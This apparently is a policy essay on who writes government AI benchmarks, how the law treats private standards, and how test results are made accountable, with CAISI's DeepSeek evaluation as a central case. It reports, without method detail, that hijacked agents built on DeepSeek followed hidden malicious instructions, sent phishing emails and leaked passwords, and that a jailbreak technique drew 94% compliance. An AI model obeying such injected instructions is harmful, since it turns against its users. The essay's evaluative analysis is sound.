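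To see how the conditions apply to an AI test, suppose a welfare ministry wants chatbots to advise people on claiming disability benefits. Four university researchers have written 400 questions about the benefit rules, and the ministry approves only chatbots that score at least 85% on them. One supplier's chatbot answers 324 questions correctly, or 81%, and fails.

**Public reasons.** The ministry must explain why it chose this test and why it set the pass mark at 85%. It might say that its telephone advisers score 85% on the same questions and that chatbots should be no worse. It can publish this explanation without releasing the questions. But Daniels wrote that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved", and the questions a supplier got wrong are part of the grounds for failing it. The ministry could meet this objection by showing a failed supplier those questions and then replacing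 them in the test.

**Relevant reasons.** The advisers' accuracy is clearly relevant. So is the ministry's fear that a higher pass mark would exclude every chatbot and leave callers in a three-hour queue, although claimants may give it less weight than the ministry does. Frequent citation by researchers gives a supplier no reason to accept that the test is right for this purpose.

**Revision and appeal.** The supplier discovers that 19 questions are based on a rule that changed in April, and that its chatbot lost all 19 points for applying the new rule. With those points restored, it scores 343 out of 400, or 85.75%, and passes. A disability charity complains that the test counts all errors equally, although a person wrongly told they don't qualify may lose thousands of pounds, while someone wrongly told they do may lose an afternoon. The ministry should hear the charity too, because the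 decision affects claimants at least as much as suppliers.

**Enforcement.** If the ministry ignores the charity, a public auditor with the power to suspend the pass mark could make it respond. If nobody has that power, the ministry can choose when to follow the other three conditions.

In a sound criticism of the framework, *The ethical canary* notes that people disagree about which reasons are relevant and even about what makes a procedure fair, so a procedure cannot avoid moral questions entirely. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* found this problem in a Canadian programme to shorten waiting times. The programme left the public out of its decisions, so nobody could tell whether the experts had chosen the reasons the public would have chosen. The welfare ministry would have made the same mistake if it had consulted only suppliers and researchers, since neither had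 a reason to mention the harm of wrongly discouraging a claim.

The conditions produce a record of why the ministry chose the pass mark, though they don't guarantee that the mark is a good one. The supplier and the charity each needed that record to object effectively.

### The argument for deferring to experts

Defenders of outside tests can reply that these requirements are too demanding. Few officials can write a good virology question, but a small group of virologists can write hundreds within months. The group supplies only a measurement, and officials who answer to elected ministers decide how to act on it. On this view, a government relies on the group in the same way that a house buyer relies on a surveyor.

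Officials in many governments lack the expertise to write and judge tests, but UK AISI employs people who can, and other governments could hire some if they paid enough. A government that spends little on technical staff can't treat the shortage as unavoidable. Officials also don't need virologists to help them decide how many false alarms the public should tolerate.

Small groups often have the necessary knowledge and can work faster than formal bodies. DualChem took about 20 months from agreement to publication, while Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline for the AI Act. But the argument also depends on the group being independent of the companies it tests. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research company Epoch AI, shows that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a group is independent. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that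 OpenAI paid for the problems and then advertised its o3 model's score on them. The two companies had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

Undisclosed funding doesn't show that the score was wrong, but it did deprive readers of a fact they needed to judge the score. Branford and Kraft go too far when they argue that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Before an agency adopts a test, it can require written disclosure of funding and of who has seen the questions.

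The argument depends most on the claim that the state keeps the final decision. Suppose an agency receives 50 test reports a year and five are wrong. If officials have no other information, they will follow all 50 and make five wrong decisions. Their signature establishes who is responsible but does not prevent the errors. If another group repeats ten of the tests each year, chosen at random, it will check only one of the wrong reports on average, but over several years the agency will learn roughly how often the test gives a wrong result.

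People can responsibly rely on someone whose work they can't check, as house buyers do with surveyors. But a buyer can pay for a second survey, complain to a professional body, and learn from how earlier buyers fared. AI testing has few rival groups and no established licensing body, and for the worst risks there are no outcomes to learn from.

Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution is presumptively illegitimate if it persistently refuses outsiders the information they need to judge it. They compare it to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, from which the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong. There is good reason to keep a weapons test secret from the public, but not from an inspector whom the agency has chosen and cleared. An agency that lets the test be kept from its inspector has in effect handed its decision to the group that wrote the test.

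Such inspectors need an institution to host them. Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce of vetted independent researchers within a body that the AI Act already provides for, such as its scientific panel. The taskforce would maintain evaluation standards that officials could use to judge a contractor's work.

The state must also be able to stop using a test. According to Branford and Kraft, RealToxicityPrompts, a popular benchmark for hateful and toxic language, relies for scoring on the Perspective API, an online service due to close. A government that built a rule on that benchmark would need a new grader, whose scores might not match the old ones.

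The argument for deference therefore works well when an agency uses a test to decide which models to examine more closely, but it doesn't justify restricting a model on the score alone. Before restricting a model, officials should set the pass mark themselves, have their own inspector examine the test, and be able to say what evidence would have led them to overrule the result.

### European law on private standards

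Courts have dealt with privately written rules for decades. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left technical detail to private standards bodies, as the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains. The former construction products law called these standards "non-mandatory texts".

According to RENFORCE Blog (2017), James Elliott Construction bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin, under a contract that required the stone to meet an Irish standard copied from a European harmonised one. In the dispute that followed, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the European standard. The Court held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) write in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* that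 this caused a "serious crisis of faith" in the idea that standards lie outside the law. In 2017, the European Parliament called for more control and accountability.

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (CJEU, 2016) also describes how closely the Commission supervised the work. The standards body had to submit a work programme, annual reports, the latest drafts and a final text for confirmation. Each test had to relate directly to a required property of the product. Drafters could normally use only one test method per property, and if they used more, they had to justify this and link the methods to each other. These requirements are sensible for AI tests too.

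Even so, this supervision did not cover the stone standard's method for measuring sulphur, which came from a separate document that the standards body had adopted without a mandate from the Commission. A harmonised AI standard that referred to an outside benchmark could have the same gap.

Lawyers disagreed about how much "part of EU law" meant. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* limits the phrase to the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Court's March 2024 judgment in *Public.Resource.Org*. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure because the standards were part of EU law through their legal effects. It based that interest on the rule of law,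 transparency, openness and good governance, according to IPPT's *CJEU, 5 March 2024* (2024).

Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, calls the decision a landmark. LexisNexis, in *CJEU* (2024), expects the reasoning to cover other standards that are mandatory or create a presumption of compliance. However, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC stress in *ECJ* (2024) that the ruling did not question their copyright.

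This would be a problem for a held-out test in a harmonised standard, because companies could not read part of what the law presumes is enough to comply. But the protection the Court overrode was for commercial interests. The EU's rules on access to documents protect public security separately, and a public interest in disclosure cannot override that protection. The Commission could probably withhold test questions about nerve agents, but would find it harder to withhold questions about hiring software on the grounds that their author wanted to sell them.

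EU law also limits what officials can delegate. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that a European authority could give private bodies clearly defined executive tasks under supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. Running a set of test questions looks like a clearly defined executive task, but deciding what counts as an unacceptable danger does not.

### American law on private rules

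US agencies often write private standards into regulations by citing them, a practice called incorporation by reference. The cited text then binds people as if the agency had printed it in full. The Director of the Federal Register must approve each citation, and the text must be reasonably available to the people it affects. Approval covers only a particular edition, so a later one has no legal force until the agency adopts it.

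Both requirements suit building codes better than AI benchmarks. A test with secret questions may not be "reasonably available" to the developers it binds. A benchmark that replaces its questions every few months would need approval each time. An agency could avoid some of this trouble by incorporating only the method, but the regulation would then omit the questions, which determine how hard the test is.

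The US Constitution also limits how much regulatory power the government can give to private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

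The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone and internet companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the companies' payments. The challengers argued that the FCC merely approved the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement, by six votes to three, because the FCC kept the authority to decide.

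On this reasoning, an agency may use a private group's test if it can reject the result. The Court did not require proof that the agency often rejects results. An agency that has the power to overrule a test but no staff who understand it could therefore meet the constitutional requirement, even though the argument for deference would not apply to it.

The company that helps the FCC is only partly comparable to a group that writes AI tests. The company estimates costs under rules that forbid it to make policy or interpret unclear provisions, and the FCC reviews its decisions. Deciding which chemistry answers are dangerous looks much more like making policy. If a regulation banned any model that failed a group's test, and let the group change the test without the agency's approval, a challenger would have a much better case.

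### Which principles reach AI tests

Most of this law applies only when a test becomes part of a binding rule or creates a presumption of compliance:

| Principle | Where it would apply to AI tests | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Courts can interpret a harmonised standard (*James Elliott*) | A test within a harmonised standard under the AI Act | Singapore's toolkits, or tests that contractors write for the AI Office |
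| The public can read the standard (*Public.Resource.Org*) | The same, unless disclosure would endanger public security | Tests without legal effect, although people can still request documents |
| A cited text must be available and fixed (incorporation by reference) | A benchmark that a US regulation requires | NIST's voluntary guidance and DualChem as a monitoring tool |
| A private body cannot have the final word (*Carter*, *Consumers' Research*) | A US rule that lets a private group decide which models people may sell | A group that only advises an agency |

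Few of the tests that governments now use fall in the middle column, partly because the AI Act's harmonised standards won't cover general-purpose models. If the AI Office restricts such a model because of a contractor's test, the restriction is a legal act that the provider can challenge in court. If the Office only monitors the model more closely, or if the American centre privately briefs a US cabinet secretary, there may be no decision to challenge.

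The law places the fewest requirements on private monitoring because monitoring binds nobody. This is defensible while a score only leads officials to ask more questions. It is harder to defend when a company delays a product after a private call from an official, because the test has then affected the public without any rule a court could examine. Daniels and Sabin's conditions can still apply, since an agency needs no statute to publish its reasons or correct a test that is shown to be wrong.

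## Who writes the questions

An official who may overrule a test needs to know which of its results depend on the authors' expertise and which on their opinions.

### Judgements that expertise doesn't settle

Suppose a test includes the question "How can I get around my country's internet filter?" An author in Berlin might mark a refusal as wrong because they are thinking of people who want to read banned news. A lawyer at a Chinese AI company would mark a helpful answer as wrong because Chinese law restricts such tools. A school's IT manager might agree with the lawyer because they are thinking of twelve-year-olds. All three could know equally well how filters work and still disagree because they imagine different users and different harms.

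Authors make this kind of judgement when they choose which risks to test, before they write any questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an American government report on a Chinese model, covers general capabilities, hacking, hijacked agents and biology. CAISI did not test whether the model treats job applicants unfairly, though far more people will encounter an AI hiring tool than a biological weapon. The choice is defensible for a security agency, but anyone who reads the report as a verdict on whether the model is "safe" also accepts the agency's priorities.

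Question writers often choose whose harm counts without realizing it, because they write about what they know. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions created most of the popular ones. A model could score well on such a test and still give poor answers about Nigerian law.

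Authors also decide which answers count as harmless. In its biology safeguards test, CAISI scores whether a model complies with a sensitive request and how much detail it gives, but not whether the detail is correct. A confident wrong answer therefore counts against a model as much as a right one. This cautious rule is probably a good one for testing safeguards, but it can make a model that gets the biology wrong look dangerous.

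Finally, someone has to choose which people or models to use as the baseline. SecureBio's virologists could not ask a colleague for help, which lowered the human baseline that models had to beat. In tests of political bias, the baseline is usually another set of models, whose answers also reflect political views.

### The ordinary tests in the DeepSeek evaluation

All these choices arose when the American testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. It ran the evaluation in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan,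 which directs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence".

Most of the benchmarks measured ordinary abilities. That December, CAISI published many of the scores again in an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. They show how much the size of DeepSeek's lag depended on the subject:

| Benchmark | Subject | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gap in points |
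|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2% | 89.0% | 1.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9% | 79.3% | 7.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 66.7% | 54.8% | 11.9 |
| CVE-Bench | Cyberattacks | 66.7% | 36.7% | 30.0 |
| Cybench | Cyberattacks | 73.5% | 40.0% | 33.5 |

An agency would report a lag of about 4 points if it averaged the two knowledge tests and about 32 if it averaged the two cyber tests. The authors' politics hardly affect whether an answer on these tests is right, because a computer or an answer key can check it. Politics could still affect which tests an agency picks. CAISI guarded against one form of this in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to a set of benchmarks in advance, so that it could not select them by their results.

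The cost comparison depended on a similar choice. CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5. Comparing models of similar ability is reasonable, but the result doesn't mean American models are cheaper in general.

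The security results are the most useful part of the evaluation, because a company in any country would want to know them before giving a DeepSeek model access to its email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for breaking safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

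Writers may keep citing such results after newer models have replaced the ones tested. In June 2026, Remler (2026) still wrote in *Red Lines* that "DeepSeek-based agents" were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, without naming the 2025 model that CAISI had tested. A month later, CAISI reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. That finding is also some evidence that CAISI's security tests are not simply biased against Chinese models.

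### The questions about Chinese state narratives

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the test as 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The difference is real, but "four times as many" sounds worse than the underlying rates, which Ticong (2025) gives in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed the narratives at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, and the American models at 2% to 3%.

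The hard part is deciding which narratives are misleading. NIST's summary credits the private benchmarks to CAISI and its partners as a group, so readers can't tell who made that decision for the political questions. The questions may have come from a project that the US State and Commerce departments were running at the time. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story from July 2025, describes a memo on the project. Officials put standard lists of questions to Chinese models in both languages. They scored whether each model engaged with a question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but its use of the same lists is only an inference.

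Some questions of this kind have factual answers. Chinese soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model that denies it is wrong. Other questions, such as who owns the disputed islands in the South China Sea, have no settled answer. The memo correctly counts support for China's claims to the islands as agreement with Beijing. But the international tribunal that rejected China's claim to historic rights in that sea in 2016 did not rule on who owns them. A model that backs China's claims takes one side of an open dispute, and calling its answer "inaccurate" requires a judgement that diplomats should make.

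CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. The score depends on which questions and narratives are included. CAISI had added to both since the DeepSeek report and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

CAISI labels this score a measure of censorship, which is a different construct. A model that discusses every subject but repeats a quarter of the talking points would score 25%. A model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics at all could score zero because it agrees with nothing, though most people would call it the more censored of the two. The officials in the Reuters story avoided this problem by scoring engagement and agreement separately.

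The announcement made these weaknesses more serious. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." But CAISI itself called the results preliminary and endorsed no developer, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. A reader who disagreed with Lutnick had a reason to doubt the tests, because his department had written some of them, run them and drawn the political conclusion.

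Hartford, who makes AI models with few safeguards, called CAISI's report on DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford objects that nobody can reproduce the private benchmarks, but only some of the benchmarks were private. Hartford also says that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, which is mistaken because the comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss. The most important objection, that CAISI did not test American models for American bias, is right. Without that test, CAISI could show that DeepSeek repeats Chinese official claims more often than American models do, but not that DeepSeek is more loyal to its government than American models are to theirs.

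CAISI could answer that its job was to look for foreign influence on Americans, and that the narrower finding is enough for that. Remler's wider argument for such testing is that cheap Chinese models carry the party's ideology into software that millions of people use. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish risk assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. Nobody could review a new set of political questions in that time, so officials would need to have the questions and reference answers checked beforehand.

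### Other authors, other answers

Several groups have since tested the same trait, and each defined a bad answer differently:

- Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, used hundreds of questions for the evaluation company Vals AI. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Chinese models leaned further on the whole, but some criticised their government freely.
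- The German company Aleph Alpha looked for balance. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of 967 sensitive topics. Repeating doctrine, changing the subject and refusing all counted as failures.
- *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids reference answers altogether. It measures how far a model's answers to 100 questions differ from those of other models. DeepSeek-R1 stood out, but the same model running on Amazon's servers did not. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the paper acknowledges that others could have changed the result.

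The agreement among these tests supports CAISI's basic finding that DeepSeek's models often favour Beijing's view. Their results vary more on how strong the tendency is, because one test counts refusals as failures while another treats them as harmless. Ozerov also found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially and led models to reason about which answer the tester expected.

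Question writers in China mark such answers by different standards. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) describes C-Eval and CMMLU, two benchmarks apparently written by university researchers that cover, among other things, how to discuss China's political system "correctly". DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals report scores in the 80s and 90s on them. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* points out that the companies most likely write the questions for the country's official check for excessive refusals themselves, and that a model can pass this check while still refusing innocent questions that come close to a forbidden subject.

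A fairer test would apply one rule to every country. Testers could collect claims by the Chinese, American, Indian and French governments that good evidence contradicts, then count how often each model repeats them. Authors from several countries would have to agree on the evidence for each claim. They would probably have to leave out claims about the sovereignty of islands, but they could keep many others.

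### How few organisations are involved

The groups that write tests for governments are few and have many connections. If they were numerous and unconnected, their biases might partly cancel out. Because it is easy to read too much into the connections, the table separates what is on record from what a suspicious reader might conclude.

| On record | Possible inference | Evidence for the inference |
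|---|---|---|
| SecureBio has contracts for biological tests with both the EU and the American centre | Both governments use the same questions | None published; SecureBio has not said which tests the American work includes |
| Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, and Scale wrote DualChem for the American centre | Meta influenced the questions or saw them | None |
| Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded SecureBio, FAR.AI and GovAI, which all work on the EU's CBRN contract | The foundation decides what they test | None, though it may choose groups that already share its priorities |
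| OpenAI developed two benchmarks that CAISI used to compare GLM-5.2 with an OpenAI model and others | The benchmarks favour OpenAI | The scores point the other way; both Anthropic models did better than OpenAI's on the software test and slightly better on the science test |

The same foundation paid for the report in which Remler asks the government for more assessments of Chinese models. The think tank that published it, the Center for a New American Security, says it keeps sole editorial control. A shared funder can narrow the range of opinion without instructing anyone, because groups that worry about other risks don't get the money to grow.

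Commercial ties create a more direct conflict of interest. Scale sells data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio tests models for OpenAI before release. Such suppliers know the models well, which governments value, but they also have a reason not to embarrass their customers. A government can't take this into account if it never asks who those customers are.

Shared tools are less worrying. CAISI runs some of its benchmarks on Inspect, the British institute's software, so an error in Inspect could affect both countries' results. But the code is public, so outsiders can check it for errors.

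### The letter from Congress

In December 2023, six leading members of the US House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST's director. They were concerned that NIST had announced no open competition for the outside research it planned to fund through its new AI Safety Institute. They also criticised AI safety researchers, who in their view often relied on one another's findings, kept methods secret, skipped peer review, and used tests that lacked construct validity. They expected NIST to hold these researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists.

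NIST responded that it was considering a competitive process and had not made any funding decisions. Two months later, it launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to advise on AI safety. That widened the discussion, but membership did not amount to a contract to write a test. The agreement behind DualChem, signed in 2025, was of a type that lets the government share staff and facilities with a partner but not pay it. The rules for awarding grants therefore did not apply, and an agency can use such an agreement to choose who writes a test without holding a competition.

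### A critique of power and a critique of scarcity

Branford and Kraft see a deeper problem than particular conflicts of interest. They argue that the benchmarking system as a whole is unjust, even though each participant may behave defensibly. They build on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary social processes can harm people even when nobody means to. In their account, benchmarks bring the winners citations, downloads and public trust, and these rewards go increasingly to rich companies. Smaller laboratories must compete on tests they did not design. The people who write and label test data often have low, unstable pay. Groups whose lives the questions leave out get worse products, and the scores don't show this.

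Branford and Kraft explain well why disclosure alone won't fix biased coverage. Their argument is weakest when it generalizes from these harms to benchmarks as a whole. They write that many prominent benchmarks do nothing more than mislead the public and exclude outsiders, but CAISI's hijacking tests gave software developers information they could act on. Two of their main examples, the secret funding of FrontierMath and Meta's use of different models for different benchmarks, look more like misconduct by particular companies than harm without wrongdoing.

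Young distinguished oppression, which limits people's development, from domination, which shuts them out of decisions. Branford and Kraft concentrate on oppression and leave domination for another time. But domination is the more obvious complaint when a government agency adopts a pass mark that the affected people had no part in choosing.

Esposito and Zhang approach the concentration of power through economics. They expect private producers to invest too little in good questions. Suppose an improvement to a test would cost £3 million and save the public £10 million by preventing bad decisions. If the producer can collect only a fifth of that benefit, it would spend £3 million to earn £2 million, so it won't make the improvement. They add that whoever controls the tests gains influence over what the public believes about AI.

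Their conclusion that governments should pay for tests follows from the premises, but the model supports less than it seems to about quality. Esposito and Zhang write a model's score as

score = true quality + systematic bias + random noise / validity

In this equation, raising "validity" reduces only the noise. Suppose the bias has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 36. Tripling validity from 1 to 3 cuts the total variance from 40 to 8, but further spending cannot bring it below 4. If the people who write a test all share a mistaken view of what a harmless answer is, hiring them to write harder questions makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the mistake. The model also assumes that better experts write harder questions. That may hold for mathematics, but the best question for testing a benefits helpline is one that claimants ask, and it may be easy.

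### Whether more authors would help

Defenders of small groups reply that some subjects have few experts, and that a larger group would write worse questions and leak them. Humanity's Last Exam, which CAISI used in its DeepSeek evaluation, is a good test of this reply. Nearly 1,000 specialists from around the world contributed to its 2,500 questions. Two organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, ran the project, set the rules for submissions and chose the final questions.

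Under one of those rules, a question could enter the exam only if leading models of the time failed it. This made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers. If models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly and are marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones, 240 questions pass the test and 21% of those are faulty. Expert reviewers can catch some of them, but not all. In 2025, the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. The organisers' own review of those subjects put the figure at about 18%.

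A test with many authors can still be flawed, though here the fault may lie as much with the filter chosen by the few people who controlled the exam. The contributors brought knowledge from hundreds of institutions but had little say over what the exam was for. An agency that wants diverse judgement has to involve more people in decisions about scope and scoring, because collecting questions from more people won't provide it.

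Rival teams are a better remedy for hidden bias than one large team, provided they really differ. If two tests have equally large but uncorrelated errors from their authors' assumptions, averaging the scores halves the variance of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the authors trained together and share a funder, averaging reduces the variance by only 10%. Concentrating test writing in a few groups is therefore a practical concern even when everyone involved is honest.

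### Rules on independence

Governments could reduce these problems with four kinds of rule, all familiar from financial auditing or public procurement.

**Disclosure** takes the least effort. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 already names the developer of each benchmark, including the two that OpenAI developed. For political or ethical questions, an agency should also publish who wrote the reference answers and what instructions they had. It can do this without revealing the questions.

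Separating the author from the evaluator would prevent one body from writing a test, running it and announcing what the results mean. NIST's AITE programme works roughly this way. Separation takes extra time, and it fails if the evaluator doesn't understand the test well enough to notice a bad question.

Competing tests would show how much results depend on who writes the questions. An agency could give the same written brief to a team in Washington and a team in Nairobi, and publish both results. If a model echoes state narratives 12% of the time on one test and 4% on the other, officials learn not to base a decision on either number alone. For tests about nerve agents, a second team would double the number of people who see dangerous material, so an agency might pay that team only to review a sample.

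**Rotation** means changing the supplier after a fixed term. EU law, for example, generally requires large companies to change auditors after ten years. A new supplier has no reason to defend the old one's mistakes. But if only three groups can write good virology questions, the work will just rotate among those three. Rotation will work better once governments have paid to train more people.

The EU AI Office began work on such rules in 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators. These are the organisations that AI companies hire to test their most advanced models under the Code of Practice. Applicants needed experience with high-quality evaluations, a strong record of writing on AI governance with a focus on evaluating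 systemic risks, or both.

These criteria favour people who understand the work, but many of them belong to the organisations that the rules will bind. The call did not seek specialists in auditing or conflicts of interest, who know how evaluators in other industries lose their independence. It also excluded the requirements for independent experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate models. Unless the office sets an equal standard for those experts elsewhere, a company's evaluator could face stricter independence rules than an expert whose findings lead the Commission to restrict the company's model.

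## Accountability and the right to challenge a result

Rules on independence make a bad test less likely, but accountability still matters when an agency acts on a bad result. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Anyone who calls an arrangement accountable should therefore be able to say who answers to whom, for what, and with what possible consequences.

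Officials can often answer only some of these questions. A contractor that writes a biology test for the EU AI Office is accountable to the office for delivering what its contract promises, and may lose future work if it fails. If the office restricts a developer's model, the office rather than the contractor owes the developer an explanation, and it can give a good one only if its own staff understand the test. Publishing the score isn't enough, because the developer also needs someone who is obliged to reply to its objections.

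### Executive Order 14409

The hardest case is the American scheme for deciding which AI models are unusually capable of cyberattacks. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" and the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define that phrase, and Budd (2026), a Republican senator, read it as leaving that choice to the NSA director too.

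The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

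Bovens's questions have these answers under the order:

| Question | Answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The NSA director, for designating a model | Several agencies build the benchmark, so nobody in particular answers for a faulty question |
| To whom? | The president, the Secretary of War, and congressional committees that can hear classified evidence | Developers, their customers and the public |
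| For what? | For following the order | Outsiders don't know the threshold, so they can't tell whether the director applied it correctly |
| With what consequences? | Dismissal, or a change in the NSA's budget or powers | A developer has no right to a correction or a retest |

The congressional committees are a real check on the agency, because they can summon its director and cut its funding. But they can only ask about errors they know of. The developer's engineers are the most likely to notice an error, and they may never see the assessment.

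Section 5(c) states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Most executive orders include this provision, so it is not a sign of special hostility to AI companies. It leaves other laws in place, so a developer could still sue under a statute or the Constitution. However, American courts usually review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences. The government could argue that a designation has no legal consequences because the developer of a covered model may refuse to take part.

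The scheme's voluntary design is also its best defence. A company that thinks the benchmark is wrong can ignore it, so it arguably needs no appeal, but the public can't opt out in the same way. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, warned that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short.

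### The framework that nobody outside has read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but had still not published it when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often litigates over executive power, had requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the scheme had. On 1 September the group sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

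The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government nevertheless withheld the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October covered 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and it released none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

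| Withheld records | Pages | Main reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law protecting cybersecurity information, and confidential deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May, listed as the record on legal authority | 7 | Confidential deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

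Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons by 6 November. The listed messages about partners begin on 25 June, so officials were approving early access for particular organisations more than a month before they finished the framework.

The security case for keeping some of this material secret is strong. A hostile government that read the benchmark would learn which attacks American officials fear most. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. A list of the organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help spies choose whom to attack.

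These reasons don't obviously apply to the procedure. An attacker gains little from learning how many days the NSA has to decide, who hears a developer's objections, or whether a developer may see its own score. If the seven pages mix such rules with sensitive details, officials could write a separate public version. The government says it cannot reasonably separate anything from the 60 pages. A judge can examine the pages in private to decide whether that is true.

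Critics also say the secrecy favours large firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller developers and those that release their models openly. They may have chosen the biggest companies because those are the most likely to have a covered model soon. Even if nobody intended it, this gives the larger companies an advantage, because a small company training its first powerful model has to plan a release date without knowing how a review works.

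### A proposal for independent assessors

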